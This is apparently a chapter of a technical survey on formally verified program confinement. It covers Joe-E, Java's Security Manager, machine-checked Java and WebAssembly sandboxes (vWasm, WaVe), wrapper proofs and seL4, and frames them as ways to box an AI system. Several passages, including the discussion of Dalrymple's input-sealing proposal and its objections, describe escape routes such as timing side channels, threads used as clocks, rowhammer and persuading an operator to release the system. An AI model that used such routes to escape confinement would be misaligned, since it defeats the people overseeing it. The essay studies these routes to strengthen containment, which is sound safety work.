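Joe-E is a subset of Java that removes ambient authority. Every Joe-E program is an ordinary Java program that has also passed a checker, which reads its source code and enforces these restrictions, among others:

- The program may not define native methods, which run machine code that the virtual machine does not check.
- It may not use reflection to get round `private`.
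- Variables that belong to a class as a whole, which any code might reach, may hold only data that nobody can change.
- It may use only those library classes and methods that Joe-E's developers have approved.

The developers call this last restriction *taming*, and it took them the most work. A reference to a file should give access to that file only, but Java's file objects have a method that returns the enclosing folder. A program could call this method repeatedly to reach the top of the disk, so Joe-E leaves it out. Another library operation opens a named file inside a given folder, but it accepts any location on the disk if the caller leaves the folder blank. Joe-E provides a wrapper that first checks that the caller has named a folder.

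Other restrictions protect objects like the Answer from callers that interrupt them. Suppose `send` printed the word before setting `used`. A boxed program could use up nearly all the memory so that the call failed between the two steps, then catch the error and call `send` again to print another word. Joe-E prevents this by not letting programs catch such errors or run clean-up code after them.

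Joe-E has no machine-checked proof. Mettler and colleagues ran over 300 small tests on the checker. They call taming by hand a substantial weakness, and note that reviewers of an earlier language, E, found that its developers had mistakenly approved several unsafe methods. But taming handles oversights more safely than the Security Manager does, because Joe-E programs can't use a method that the tamers overlook. Under the Security Manager, a method is open to everyone if its author forgets to add the call that checks permission.

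Joe-E also doesn't limit how much processor time or memory a program uses, so a boxed program could still signal by varying how much of them it uses, as in Lampson's last example. Removing the clock would make it harder for the program to receive such signals, but it could still send them. The designer would also have to remove threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, because one thread can act as a clock by counting while another works.

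The strictest use of Joe-E is to write *functionally pure* methods, which change nothing outside themselves and return results that depend only on their arguments. Finifter, Mettler and colleagues (2008), in *Verifiable functional purity in java*, use Joe-E to establish purity from a method's declaration, without examining what the method does. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a plug-in that turns the bytes of an image file into a picture. Its declaration allows it to receive only bytes and return only a grid of colour values, and the checker ensures that the plug-in object can never change. The plug-in therefore cannot carry anything over from one image to the next, as Lampson required of a confined program. The restrictions can also be applied to larger programs, since the developers converted an existing library of over 10,000 lines that parses web pages.

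A malicious plug-in can still return the wrong picture without breaking the guarantee. This hardly matters for a holiday photograph, but a plug-in that processes hospital scans could remove a tumour from one.

Java Card, the edition of Java for smart cards such as bank cards and SIM cards, is restricted partly because the chips are small. Its classic version has no threads, no reflection and only a small library. Its virtual machine also contains a firewall between applets. An applet with a reference to another applet's object cannot use that object unless the other applet has declared it shareable.

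### Granting influence one object at a time

In a language like Joe-E, a reference to an object is permission to use it. The operator controls the boxed program's influence by choosing which objects to pass in, and each object's methods determine how much influence it gives. An object that represents a folder but has no method for reaching its parent folder does the same job as the folder monitor. To reduce a permission, the operator wraps the object in another with fewer methods, as with `out` in the Answer.

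Mettler and colleagues use a currency to show that such an object can enforce a rule of its own. A purse object holds a balance and has a method that takes a stated amount from another purse. The transfer fails if the currencies differ, the amount is negative, or the other purse holds too little. Each transfer subtracts an amount from one purse and adds the same amount to the other, so callers cannot change the total by making transfers. Only code with a reference to a separate currency object can create money. A reviewer can verify all this by reading only two short classes, because no other code can access the balances.

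Suppose an operator gives a boxed purchasing agent a purse with 50 euros and an object through which it can order laboratory supplies. If nobody adds money to the purse, then

$$\text{for every program } P:\quad \mathrm{Spent}(P) \le 50 \text{ euros}$$

Unlike the hospital, the operator can limit the loss in advance without judging any particular order. But this limits only the money spent, and 50 euros might buy something dangerous. The operator could restrict the ordering object to a list of harmless products, but would then have to decide which products are harmless, both alone and in combination.

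In permission systems generally, operations that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. OpenJDK notes that some of the Security Manager's permissions let a program use a series of safe operations to get an effect that would require a more powerful permission to get directly. In Joe-E, a program with one object for reading a private file and another for sending messages can leak the file, although either object alone might be fine.

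### What the proofs cover

Klein and Nipkow (2006), in *A Machine-Checked Model for a Java-Like Language, Virtual Machine and Compiler*, prove type safety for a simplified Java called Jinja. They wrote the definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Such checking is worthwhile for definitions of this size because even specialists make mistakes. Klein and Nipkow point out serious errors in two earlier publications, one of them Nipkow's own.

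They define the source language, the virtual machine, the bytecode verifier and the compiler in one model, and prove that:

- a source program that passes the type rules never gets stuck on an operation that makes no sense;
- bytecode that satisfies the virtual machine's type rules never causes a type error when it runs;
- the verifier applies those rules correctly;
- the compiler preserves a program's meaning, and turns well-typed source into well-typed bytecode.

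A hostile author can write bytecode by hand, without using the compiler, so a sandbox depends on the results about the virtual machine and the verifier. Together they give a theorem about every program:

$$\text{for every program } P:\quad \text{if the verifier accepts } P, \text{ then no run of } P \text{ causes a type error}$$

Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because the verifier checks a stricter rule than freedom from type errors. Klein and Nipkow's earlier paper, *Verified Bytecode Verifiers*, proves the correctness of an executable verifier for a significant subset of the Java virtual machine, so this part of the argument covers a working algorithm as well as the rules it applies.

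However, Jinja is much smaller than Java. It has objects, inheritance, loops and exceptions, but its only operators are addition and a test for equality. It has no arrays, threads or reflection. It also has no `private`, because a field declaration consists only of a name and a type. The argument about the Answer needs `private` as much as it needs type safety, because without `private` a program could read `out` without committing a type error. To prove the Answer safe, someone would have to add access rules to the model and prove that they hold.

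A Jinja program also has no way to affect the outside. Its state consists of objects in memory and the values of variables, and the language has no instruction that prints or opens a file. Effect exclusivity therefore holds automatically in the model. In a real Java system, the library provides the outside effects, partly through native code that the theorem does not cover.

The model also omits two parts of a typical Java runtime. A *just-in-time compiler* translates bytecode into the processor's own instructions while the program runs, to make it faster. Klein and Nipkow's proof covers a different compiler, which translates source into bytecode. If the just-in-time compiler wrongly removes a type check, the program that runs is no longer the one the verifier accepted. (Later proofs, about WebAssembly, do cover the translation into machine code.) A *garbage collector* finds objects the program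 can no longer reach and reuses their memory. If it reuses the memory of an object the program can still reach, an old reference may point to a new object of a different type. This error cannot occur in Jinja, which always gives a new object an unused address and never reclaims memory.

Andreas Lochbihler extended the model to threads. His version covers arrays, locks, and starting, interrupting and waiting for threads, and it includes a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Threads complicate type safety because processors and compilers reorder reads and writes to save time, so one thread may see another's changes out of order. Java's *memory model* specifies which values a thread may read in such cases. *The Java Memory Model is Type Safe* (Lochbihler, 2012) formalises the memory model and connects it to the rest of the language. *A Machine-Checked, Type-Safe Model of Java Concurrency*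 also examines how threads affect Java's wider security guarantees. Lochbihler's compiler does no optimisation, whereas just-in-time compilers do a great deal.

The Answer shows that a type-safe program can still break its specification once threads are available. Suppose the boxed program starts two threads, one calling `yes` and the other `no`. Both may read `used` as false before either sets it to true, and then both print. The box has printed two words, although every operation received values of the right type. A lock around `send` fixes this, and a proof has to show that the lock works for every order in which the threads could run.

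Besides the academic models of Java Card, there is a certified commercial product. In 2008 engineers from the card maker Gemalto reported that its certification included all the formal proofs needed for the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. A certificate covers only one version of one product and the security functions that its maker listed. Desktop Java's library is far larger and changes constantly, so a comparable proof would take much more work to produce and keep up to date.

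### Where deployed Java failed

*Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code* (Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues, 2010) reviews 36 security flaws in Java from an earlier survey. Fourteen let an attacker run arbitrary code. Seven of those were in the bytecode verifier, which must be correct for type safety to hold. The other seven were in the code around it, such as class loading, signature checks, reflection and libraries for reading particular file formats. Most of the remaining flaws crashed the virtual machine, opened forbidden network connections or exposed files and other information.

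Library flaws can be so damaging because Java has one large trusted computing base. Cappos and colleagues counted about 1,800 native methods in some 500 classes in one version of Java 6. The surrounding library code has to check each request before passing it on, and it sits in the same packages as code that needs no special privileges. The researchers describe a flaw in the code that reads saved calendar objects that let an attacker gain every permission. All the faulty code was ordinary Java that the verifier correctly accepted, so even a proof of type safety for all of Java would not have ruled out the flaw.

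Their own sandbox uses a restricted form of Python, called Repy, and a small trusted kernel that offers 32 calls. These cover network connections, files in a single folder, threads, random numbers and a few other services. Everything else runs above the kernel in isolated *security layers*. Each layer receives a set of functions from the layer below and passes a set, possibly a smaller one, to the layer above. Code at the boundary checks that each call has arguments of the right type, and copies any data that the caller could otherwise change after the check. An attacker who takes over a layer gains only the functions that the layer already had. The library for reading saved objects, for example, has no more power than the sandboxed program.

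To test the idea, Cappos and colleagues asked what each Java flaw would have done in a sandbox built this way. Three of them judged the flaws independently, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They report that the design would likely have prevented at least 6 of the 8 applicable flaws that allowed arbitrary code to run. The published descriptions of the other two gave too little detail to tell. The six flaws they excluded as not applicable were all in the verifier, which has no close counterpart in their system. Counting those six lowers the share that the design would likely have prevented from 75 per cent to 43 per cent.

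Even the higher figure is the designers' judgement about hypothetical flaws. It also concerns flaws in Java's library, and the new sandbox could have flaws that Java did not. Its kernel runs on the standard Python interpreter, and Cappos and colleagues accept that a memory-safety error in the interpreter would allow arbitrary code to run there too. Still, moving libraries out of the trusted part complements Klein and Nipkow's proof, because the move addresses faulty libraries and the proof addresses a faulty verifier. The most serious flaws in Java's record include equal numbers of each.

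Some of the surveyed flaws let programs make forbidden network connections. Cappos and colleagues mark these as "allowed" in their design, which they built for network experiments on volunteers' computers, because many of those experiments need to connect to arbitrary machines. Owners who disliked this could add a layer that restricted the destinations. A connection that counts as an escape from a browser's sandbox is therefore permitted in this design.

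### The end of the Security Manager

In 2021 OpenJDK marked the Security Manager for removal in a future version of Java. The threat it was designed for had largely gone because browsers had stopped running applets. It was also little help against newer threats, and by OpenJDK's count it could not address 19 of the 25 kinds of software weakness that a 2020 industry list ranked as most dangerous. It also could not stop attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, which affect every design in which hostile code shares a processor with secrets.

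OpenJDK also argues that developers found the Security Manager too hard to use. To let a program read files from only one folder, a developer had to work out and grant every other permission that the program and its libraries needed. The checks slowed programs down, and Java left them off by default for programs started from the command line. Many developers who switched the Security Manager on granted their code every permission.

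Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager. Mullan and Buckley explain that supporting it required over 1,000 library methods to check permissions and over 1,200 to raise their own privileges, and that the maintainers had to review every change to any of them. The maintainers had also written about 4,000 tests for it. Once it is gone, Mullan and Buckley write, "the concept of a sandbox will no longer exist" in Java. They expect to delete over 50,000 lines of code, including tests.

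The maintainers gave up the Security Manager, whose guarantee depended on thousands of separate decisions in a growing library, because few people used it and the work never ended. None of their reasons was that isolation by type safety is impossible. A checker like Joe-E's does not need the Security Manager, since it restricts programs before they run, but its developers would also have to review any new library methods they wanted to offer.

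Mullan and Buckley recommend restricting Java programs from outside, with containers, virtual machines or the operating system's own controls. These put one boundary around the whole Java runtime, so they cannot give different permissions to different parts of the code inside it. Firmstone (2021), in a mailing-list message headed *JEP 411*, objected that developers had no practical way to set such separate permissions themselves. A sandbox made from class loaders would have to block access to the class that describes other classes, which he considered far too restrictive, and it could not grant permissions while a program ran. He predicted that Java would become "a zone of implicit trust", much as C already was for Java programs that call it.

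## WebAssembly compilers and runtimes with machine-checked proofs

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is an instruction set for an imaginary processor, designed so that web pages could run fast code written in languages such as C, C++ and Rust. It has no library to remove, whereas Joe-E's developers had to remove most of Java's before they could confine anything. A Wasm program, called a *module*, can reach nothing outside itself except what its *host*, the program that runs it, provides.

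### What a module can reach

A module keeps its data in *linear memory*, a single block of bytes numbered from zero. An address in Wasm is a position in this block, so no address refers to the host's memory. An access past the end of the block must stop the program. The module's instructions are stored elsewhere, so it cannot overwrite them. The module can jump only to marked places within the current function. It calls other functions either directly or through a position in a table, and the implementation checks each table call.

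To affect anything else, the module has to call an *imported function*, which the host supplies. Every module lists its imports, and the list is its interface. If the host supplies only two functions, `yes` and `no`, and each ends the run, the result is the yes/no box for any language that compiles to Wasm.

Mozilla compiles some of Firefox's own code to Wasm and then to machine code, which can no longer jump to unexpected parts of the browser or use memory outside its own region.

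These restrictions protect the host from the module, which can still be compromised through its own bugs. *MSWasm* (Michael, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2022; revised April 2026) points out that attackers can exploit memory errors in C code compiled to Wasm almost as easily as in ordinary C programs. If a sandboxed image decoder has such an error, a malicious image can take it over and use all its imports. The designer should therefore assume that an attacker controls every call the module makes, even if its author was honest.

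The restrictions also hold only if the implementation enforces them. Processors do not run Wasm directly, so a compiler has to translate it, and the compiler is part of the trusted computing base. One common technique is to reserve eight gigabytes of address space for each module, four for its memory and four that are kept inaccessible. An address in Wasm is the sum of two 32-bit numbers, so it fits in 33 bits and always falls within the eight gigabytes. Chainguard's *CVE-2023-26489* describes a bug that made the compiler in Wasmtime, a widely used Wasm runtime, compute some addresses with 35 bits. A module could then read and write memory up to about 34 billion bytes from the start of its own. The advisory rates the bug's severity 9.9 out of 10.

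### How vWasm confines a module

Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, present a compiler called vWasm with a machine-checked proof that its output stays in the sandbox. It translates Wasm into code for x64, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers, in three stages:

1. A front end translates the module into a simpler internal language and optimises it. Nobody has to trust or verify this stage.
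2. A sandboxing pass rewrites the result so that it cannot leave the sandbox. The proof is about this stage.
3. A printer writes the rewritten program out as x64 assembly code, almost line for line. This stage has no proof, so users have to trust it.

The sandboxing pass confines most memory accesses with a single instruction. Suppose the module has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ bytes of memory and writes one byte to address 70,000. Before the write, the compiled program keeps only the last 16 bits of the address, which turns 70,000 into 4,464. The result is always between 0 and 65,535, whatever address the module computes. Where this method does not work, the pass inserts a comparison and a branch.

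The Wasm standard requires a program to stop when it uses an address past the end of its memory. A program compiled with vWasm may instead corrupt its own data and keep running. Bosamiya and colleagues accept this because the damage stays inside the sandbox, and they note that vWasm could be changed to stop the program immediately.

Shortening the address is useless if the program can skip that instruction and jump straight to the write. The proof therefore treats the two instructions as a group and shows that the program can enter a group only at its start and leave only at its end. This is easy to prove for jumps with a fixed destination, but takes more work for returns and table calls, where the program computes the destination as it runs.

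To state the theorem, Bosamiya and colleagues wrote a model of the part of x64 that vWasm uses. The state of the modelled machine includes a flag that reads AllOk as long as nothing invalid has happened, such as an access outside the module's memory or a jump to forbidden code. In simplified form, the theorem is

$$\text{for every program } P \text{ and every } n:\quad \mathrm{flag}\big(\text{state after } n \text{ steps of } \mathrm{compile}(P)\big) = \text{AllOk}$$

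The theorem assumes that the run starts in a valid state, at a valid place in the code and with a sandbox of reasonable size. The compiler may also reject a program, such as one that calls a nonexistent function. Since $n$ can be any number, the theorem covers programs that never stop. The proof is another induction, in which each group of instructions leaves the flag at AllOk.

Klein and Nipkow proved that their compiler for a simplified Java preserves a program's meaning, but the vWasm theorem does not cover this property. When Bosamiya and colleagues tested vWasm with random programs that check their own arithmetic, they found and fixed more than 15 bugs that could produce wrong results. None of them compromised the sandbox. A proof of correct translation would have ruled out these bugs, but it would also have had to cover the front end, including every optimisation.

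Bosamiya and colleagues report that even this narrower proof runs to about 3,500 lines out of about 15,000 in total, and that the whole project took about two person-years.

The remaining trusted parts are:

- F*, the language in which they wrote the compiler and its proof, and Z3, the automatic prover that F* relies on;
- the OCaml system, which turns the verified compiler into a program that runs;
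- the model of x64 and the statement of the theorem;
- the printer, and the assembler that turns its output into machine code.

Johnson, Thien and colleagues describe VeriWasm in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"). It takes the opposite approach to vWasm by checking the machine code that an industrial compiler produces, so the compiler may have bugs as long as the checker catches their effects. Bosamiya and colleagues report that VeriWasm missed a bug that let code escape from two Wasm runtimes, because its specification treated signed numbers wrongly. They argue that a verified compiler reduces the risk of such specification errors, since it can restrict itself to a small and simple part of x64, whereas a checker has to handle whatever an optimising compiler produces, but that ideally one would use both.

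Bosamiya and colleagues exclude leaks through timing and other side effects, attacks on the hardware, and programs that use up the machine's resources. They also assume that the host does not give the module overly powerful imports.

### Borrowing Rust's guarantee

Their second compiler, rWasm, has no machine-checked proof. It translates a module into Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects programs that might misuse memory. Rust's `unsafe` keyword switches off some of these checks, so rWasm begins its output with a declaration forbidding the keyword. Because the Rust compiler then checks that output, a bug in rWasm may produce a program that gives wrong answers or that Rust rejects, but not one that accesses memory outside its own. Like the argument for Java, this one relies on type safety. However, rWasm's output does not use even Rust's standard library, so the module has no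 library functions to call.

The guarantee depends on the Rust compiler being correct, and the compiler is large and unverified. Bosamiya and colleagues rely on the compiler's track record. Rust's maintainers treat any hole in the type system as a security flaw, even if nobody knows how to exploit it.

| | vWasm | rWasm |
|---|---|---|
| Development effort | about two person-years | one person-month |
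| Run time on 30 benchmark programs | 3.5 to 7.5 times that of other compilers | 3 to 26 per cent longer than three of the four fastest runtimes; almost twice that of the fastest |
| Converting an image, compared with unprotected code | 3.8 times as long | 1.3 times as long |
| Average time to compile a benchmark | 16 seconds | 137 seconds |

vWasm is slow because its front end does little optimisation, not because of the proof. When Bosamiya and colleagues switched off the sandboxing pass, run times changed by only 0.2 per cent. Better optimisation in the front end would need no new proofs. Even now, vWasm is on average two to three times as fast as the Wasm interpreters they tested.

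The image test ran an old library with a known security hole on a file that exploits it. The unprotected program crashed in a state that the attacker controlled. With either compiler, the module stopped and control returned safely to the host.

### Carrying out a module's requests

A vWasm-compiled module with no imports can only compute. To affect anything outside the sandbox, it must import functions whose code runs with the host's full powers. Many hosts offer a standard set of these functions, the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), which includes calls for opening files and connecting to other computers.

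*WaVe* (Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this code fails. Wasmer, another Wasm runtime, has a call that deletes a folder. The code takes the location from the module, checks that it is inside the module's own folder, and stores the checked and translated location in a new variable. It then passes the *original* location to the operating system, so a module can delete any folder the host can. Eight other calls in Wasmer use the checked location. Wasm's memory rules don't prevent this bug, because the module doesn't break any of them.

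WaVe is a runtime that implements WASI's 45 calls and comes with a proof that they follow three rules. Every memory access made for the module stays in the module's linear memory, every file access stays in its assigned folder, and every network connection uses a permitted protocol and goes to an address on a list that the module cannot change.

The proof works by keeping an imaginary record of effects. For each operating-system function that WaVe uses, the developers wrote down which effects it can have, such as "writes this many bytes starting here" or "opens this location". When Prusti, an automatic verifier, reaches a call to one of these functions in WaVe's code, it adds the effects to the record and checks that they obey the rules for every possible value of the arguments. If it can't establish this, WaVe does not compile. Prusti would have rejected Wasmer's mistake, since nothing guarantees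 that the original location is inside the folder.

Each call keeps a safe record safe, so the rules hold after any sequence of calls with any arguments, as the folder monitor required.

To check that a file location is inside the module's folder, WaVe first replaces every link in the location with its target. It then interprets the location relative to the folder and tracks the depth, adding one for each folder name and subtracting one for each `..`, which means "go up a level". The depth must never fall below zero. Checking only the final depth would miss files outside the folder such as `../secret.txt`, whose depth is −1 after its first part but 0 at the end. A bug in the code that replaces links could still make it pick the wrong file, but the verifier has confirmed that no links remain in its result, so the file is at least inside the folder.

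The three rules take up 43 lines, and the description of Linux and macOS takes 567. Johnson, Laufer and colleagues count 1,357 trusted lines out of 7,264, including the extensions they had to make to Prusti. They also have to trust Prusti itself and the operating system. They tested their description of the operating system with automatically generated calls for 24 hours and found one bug: WaVe did not close a folder when it shut a sandbox down. This could eventually exhaust the host's supply of open files, but it doesn't break isolation.

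WaVe's speed compares well with Wasmtime's. In a test with the SQLite database, handling requests took 1.11 times as long as the operating system's share of the work, against 1.59 times for Wasmtime. The developers attribute this largely to luck, because code simple enough to verify also happens to be easy for a compiler to optimise.

The guarantee assumes that each module has only one thread and that nobody else uses its folder, since another program could otherwise replace a folder with a link just after WaVe had checked it. The folder also must not contain special files such as Linux's `/proc/self/mem`. Writing to that file changes the memory of the running process, so a module could use a permitted file write to overwrite the runtime itself.

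Under WaVe, a module can write any data to its folder and, if the list of allowed connections includes a database server, send any data to that server. The network rule limits where a module can connect but not what it sends. If the server deletes records when it receives a certain command, the module can delete them by sending that command.

### Wrappers that check what a module asks for

A host can reduce this influence by putting its own code between the module and the outside. Sammler, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *The High-Level Benefits of Low-Level Sandboxing*, prove a general theorem about when such code has *robust safety*, meaning that the trusted code keeps to its policy whatever untrusted code runs alongside it. They checked the proof with Coq, a proof assistant.

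Suppose an operating system has a function `unsafe_print` that overflows a buffer when it receives a number with more than three digits. The policy forbids calling it with a number above 999. The host's code only prints the number 42, which it keeps in memory. Untrusted code could break the policy by calling `unsafe_print` with 1000, or by guessing where the 42 is stored and replacing it with a number above 999. The sandbox therefore has to stop untrusted code from changing the host's memory and from making any operating-system call directly. Sammler and colleagues prove that these two kinds of isolation are enough.

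The host can then give the untrusted code a *wrapper*, a function that checks its argument before passing it on:

```text
checked_print(x):
    if x < 1000:
        unsafe_print(x)
    else:
        stop
```

Untrusted code can call `checked_print` with any value at all, including one that is not a number, in which case the comparison fails and nothing reaches `unsafe_print`. If $T$ is the host's trusted code, including its wrappers, the theorem has the form

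$$\text{for every untrusted program } U:\quad \text{every sequence of system calls by } T \text{ with } U \text{ obeys the policy}$$

provided that $T$ passes a type check in which it assumes *nothing* about the values it gets from $U$. The host's developers never have to look at $U$. They check their own code once, as if every value from the sandbox could be anything.

The policy in this example has a flaw, however. The wrapper lets −5000 through because it is not above 999, so the theorem still holds. But −5000 has more than three digits, so the buffer may overflow. The example is deliberately artificial and the proof does not depend on it, but it shows how easily even a one-line policy can differ from what its writers meant.

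Checking gets harder when the module passes the address of a value instead of the value itself. If the wrapper reads the number, finds 42, and reads it again to print it, another thread in the sandbox may have changed it to 1000 in between. So the wrapper has to copy the value into the host's memory and then check the copy. It also has to check that the address is in the sandbox, because the wrapper can write to the host's memory and a module could trick it into doing so.

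Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the operating system crashes if a program reads from a file it has already closed. To prevent this, the wrapper keeps the real file handle in a private table and gives the module a ticket number. When the module presents a ticket, the wrapper removes it from the table. A successful read returns a new ticket with the data, but closing the file returns no ticket. If two threads present the same ticket, one to read and one to close, only the request that arrives first succeeds.

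The policies in the theorem are rules about a single sequence of calls, of the kind Schneider showed a monitor can enforce, so they don't include secrecy. Sammler and colleagues' model lets untrusted code read the host's memory but not write to it. A host with secrets needs a stronger sandbox such as vWasm, which confines reads too. The model also assumes that the sandbox works. The vWasm theorem establishes this for real machine code, but the two proofs use different models of the machine, and joining them would take further proof.

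The wrapper theorem gives the best account so far of how a sandboxed program can affect the world within proven limits, because the host's developers choose the policy. If the wrapper controls an insulin pump, the policy could set a maximum hourly dose that no program in the sandbox could exceed. As in the hospital example, a permitted dose can still be wrong for a particular patient.

### Sealing inputs instead of outputs

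The designs so far try to limit what gets out of the sandbox, but David A. Dalrymple (davidad) argues in *Side-channels*, a LessWrong post, that it is much easier to limit what gets in. Someone outside can use a precise clock, a microphone or a magnetic sensor to find out what a computer is doing, and it is very difficult to block them all. A program inside has no such instruments. If it correctly computes a fixed mathematical function, its result depends only on its input, regardless of where the computer is or who built it.

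We can write this as an equation. Let $s_n(x, W)$ be the complete state of the boxed process after $n$ steps, where $x$ is its input and $W$ is everything else about the world. If the runtime is *deterministic*, each state depends only on the one before, so by induction

$$s_n(x, W) = s_n(x, W') \quad \text{for every } n \text{ and all worlds } W, W'$$

This is noninterference in the opposite direction, where the outside world must not affect what the boxed process observes. In this direction, noninterference does not conflict with usefulness, because the process can produce an answer while learning nothing beyond $x$.

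Wasm suits this purpose because a module has no clock, network or source of randomness unless the host supplies one, and its instructions are deterministic except for some floating-point "not a number" results. Dalrymple points out that blockchains already run fully deterministic Wasm, since every computer on the network must get the same result. The host would have to omit the standard WASI calls, or at least those that read the clock. WaVe's three rules do not restrict clock access.

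However, the input $x$ also comes from the world, and a capable process might infer a lot from it. Dalrymple therefore also requires that the input be just as likely in a universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds had built the AI. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this condition, and simulated collisions between random shapes come fairly close. He claims that an AI trained under both conditions for one specific task could not learn any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry.

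Readers of the post raised several objections.

One reader pointed out that the rounding of sums reveals how the computer does arithmetic. If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, the total's last digits may differ from those of a sum done in order. Dalrymple replied that binary floating-point numbers are natural enough for many alien computers to have them, and the reader answered that every detail of the format still gives away a few more bits of information. The equation does not help with this. Determinism hides the computation's surroundings, but the rounding rules are part of the function that the process computes, which human engineers defined.

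β-redex doubted that anyone could build such a sandbox, since modern processors "leak information like a sieve". Dalrymple at first answered that these leaks run outwards. But in the attack known as Spectre, the sandboxed program itself learns secrets from its host. Dalrymple's reply was that it needs something nondeterministic to do so, such as a clock, or memory that it shares with another thread (which can stand in for a clock, as in Java).

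Another commenter called this circular, because removing all nondeterminism prevents such leaks by definition, and the question is whether anyone can remove it. The commenter suggested that a program might have a clock that no interface lists. In some memory chips, writing to one row fast enough flips bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called rowhammer. A program could insert another instruction between the writes and count how many writes it takes to flip a bit, which would indicate how long the instruction takes. The commenter wasn't sure this would work, but thought nobody could rule out something like it. I think this is the strongest objection. The equation assumes that the computer carries out each step correctly, and the program can use rowhammer to make that assumption false. The vWasm proof excludes rowhammer for the same reason.

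Random hardware errors are less of a threat. Dalrymple cites error rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours for memory in large computing clusters, and estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took one to three million device-hours. That gives 0.0002 to 0.06 expected faults. A run a hundred times as long could have up to six, but a bit flipped by a cosmic ray carries no information about biology. A follow-up post, *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022), concludes from this that the probability of a leak is zero, which goes too far. Dalrymple concedes that no engineering is absolutely free of faults.

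Training an AI system deterministically is also harder than running one Wasm module deterministically, because training is spread over many graphics processors, whose timing can affect the order of operations. Dalrymple thinks a lab could enforce a fixed order with no noticeable loss of speed, but he does not expect labs to do so by default.

Sealing a program's inputs would make it harder for the program to target a harmful output. A program that knows nothing about human psychology would struggle to write a message that persuades its operator to release it. But Dalrymple's conditions rule out the usual training data for language models, and he names web text and YouTube videos as examples of careless choices. They also rule out many of the tasks people most want help with, such as designing a medicine, because that requires the same knowledge of biochemistry a program would need to design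 a poison. A program could still play Go, which doesn't require knowing that humans exist.

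## The seL4 kernel and the hardware beneath its proof

The Wasm sandboxes all run on top of an operating system, and WaVe's developers had to trust their own description of how Linux and macOS behave. The core of an operating system, its *kernel*, runs in the processor's most privileged mode and has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can undo any sandbox above it. Mainstream kernels have millions of lines of code, far too many to verify in full. seL4 has fewer than 10,000, and researchers in Sydney have proved a series of theorems about them.

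### How seL4 keeps programs apart

A kernel isolates programs using the processor's memory management unit. Each program has its own set of memory addresses, and the unit translates every address into a physical location using tables that only the kernel can change. If the tables for two programs have no locations in common, neither program can read or write the other's memory, whatever instructions it runs. To do anything beyond computing in its own memory, a program normally has to ask the kernel through a *system call*.

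Most kernels contain file systems, network code and device drivers. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which leaves these to ordinary programs and provides little more than threads, memory, messages and access control.

A program can use a kernel object, such as a thread or a page of memory, only through a *capability*, which combines a reference to the object with a set of access rights. Capabilities serve the same purpose as object references in Joe-E, but the kernel stores them in its own memory. The program refers to each one by an address. It can make up an address, but the kernel rejects any that does not lead to a capability the program holds.

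When the machine starts, seL4 gives one initial thread authority over everything. This thread divides the system into *partitions*, gives each the capabilities it should have, and then destroys itself. The security theorems apply from that moment.

### Functional correctness

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. If $C$ is the code and $A$ the specification, then for every starting state $s$ and every sequence of events $a$,

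$$\mathrm{execution}(C, s, a) \subseteq \mathrm{execution}(A, s, a)$$

where each side is the set of states that the system can reach. Computer scientists call this relation *refinement*. For example, the specification says that the scheduler picks some thread that is ready to run, without saying which. The C code follows a definite rule, and since the rule always picks a ready thread, the code refines the specification.

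A refinement proof defines when a state of the code matches a state of the specification, then shows that whenever the code takes a step from a matching state, the specification can take a step to a state that matches the code's new one. By induction, they match throughout every run. Klein and colleagues model a user program as something that may, at any time, make any change to the memory it can access. The theorem therefore covers every program, including faulty and malicious ones.

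So if the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never loops forever, and never overruns a buffer because of a malformed request.

Klein and colleagues report that the proof took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on work specific to seL4 and the rest on reusable tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The research group, Trustworthy Systems, gives 25 person-years for design, implementation and proof together. The proof has 200,000 lines and covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. Students using the kernel and engineers moving it to another processor found 16 defects in the code before work on the C proof began in earnest, and the proof team then found another 144.

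Klein and colleagues concede that the kernel may still have any bug that its specification has. For example, Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody had proved that the specification of a system call that waits for a signal from another program gives callers what the reference manual leads them to expect. Developers who verified a library on top of seL4 had assumed that it does. By July 2026 the missing proofs were almost complete for a few cases.

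The 2009 theorem also assumed that the compiler translates the C code correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a further proof that the kernel's machine code implements the C code. On the processors this proof supports, users no longer have to trust the compiler.

### Integrity and one-way flow

A kernel can match its specification and still let programs interfere with each other, if the specification allows it. In *seL4 enforces integrity* (2011), Sewell and colleagues ruled out one kind of interference by proving that a program can change the system's state, including through system calls, only in ways its capabilities authorise. They also proved that in a suitable configuration no program can gain authority beyond what the policy gives it. Their running example is a device that connects one terminal to several networks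 with different levels of secrecy, without letting information pass between them.

Integrity limits what a program can change but not what it can learn. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved a theorem about learning, for the same C code. A policy states which partitions may send information to which others. Write $s \sim_p t$ if everything that partition $p$ can read is the same in states $s$ and $t$. Let $\mathrm{sources}(n, s, p)$ be the partitions that the policy allows to influence $p$, directly or through others, during the next $n$ steps from $s$. A step is everything that one partition does between two ticks of the timer, or an action of the scheduler. The theorem says that for all reachable states $s$ and $t$, every $n$ and every $p$,

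$$\text{if } s \sim_{\text{scheduler}} t \text{ and } s \sim_q t \text{ for every } q \in \mathrm{sources}(n, s, p), \text{ then } s' \sim_p t'$$

where $s'$ and $t'$ are any states that the machine can reach from $s$ and $t$ in $n$ steps. In words, what $p$ can read later depends only on the scheduler and on the partitions that the policy allows to influence $p$ in that time.

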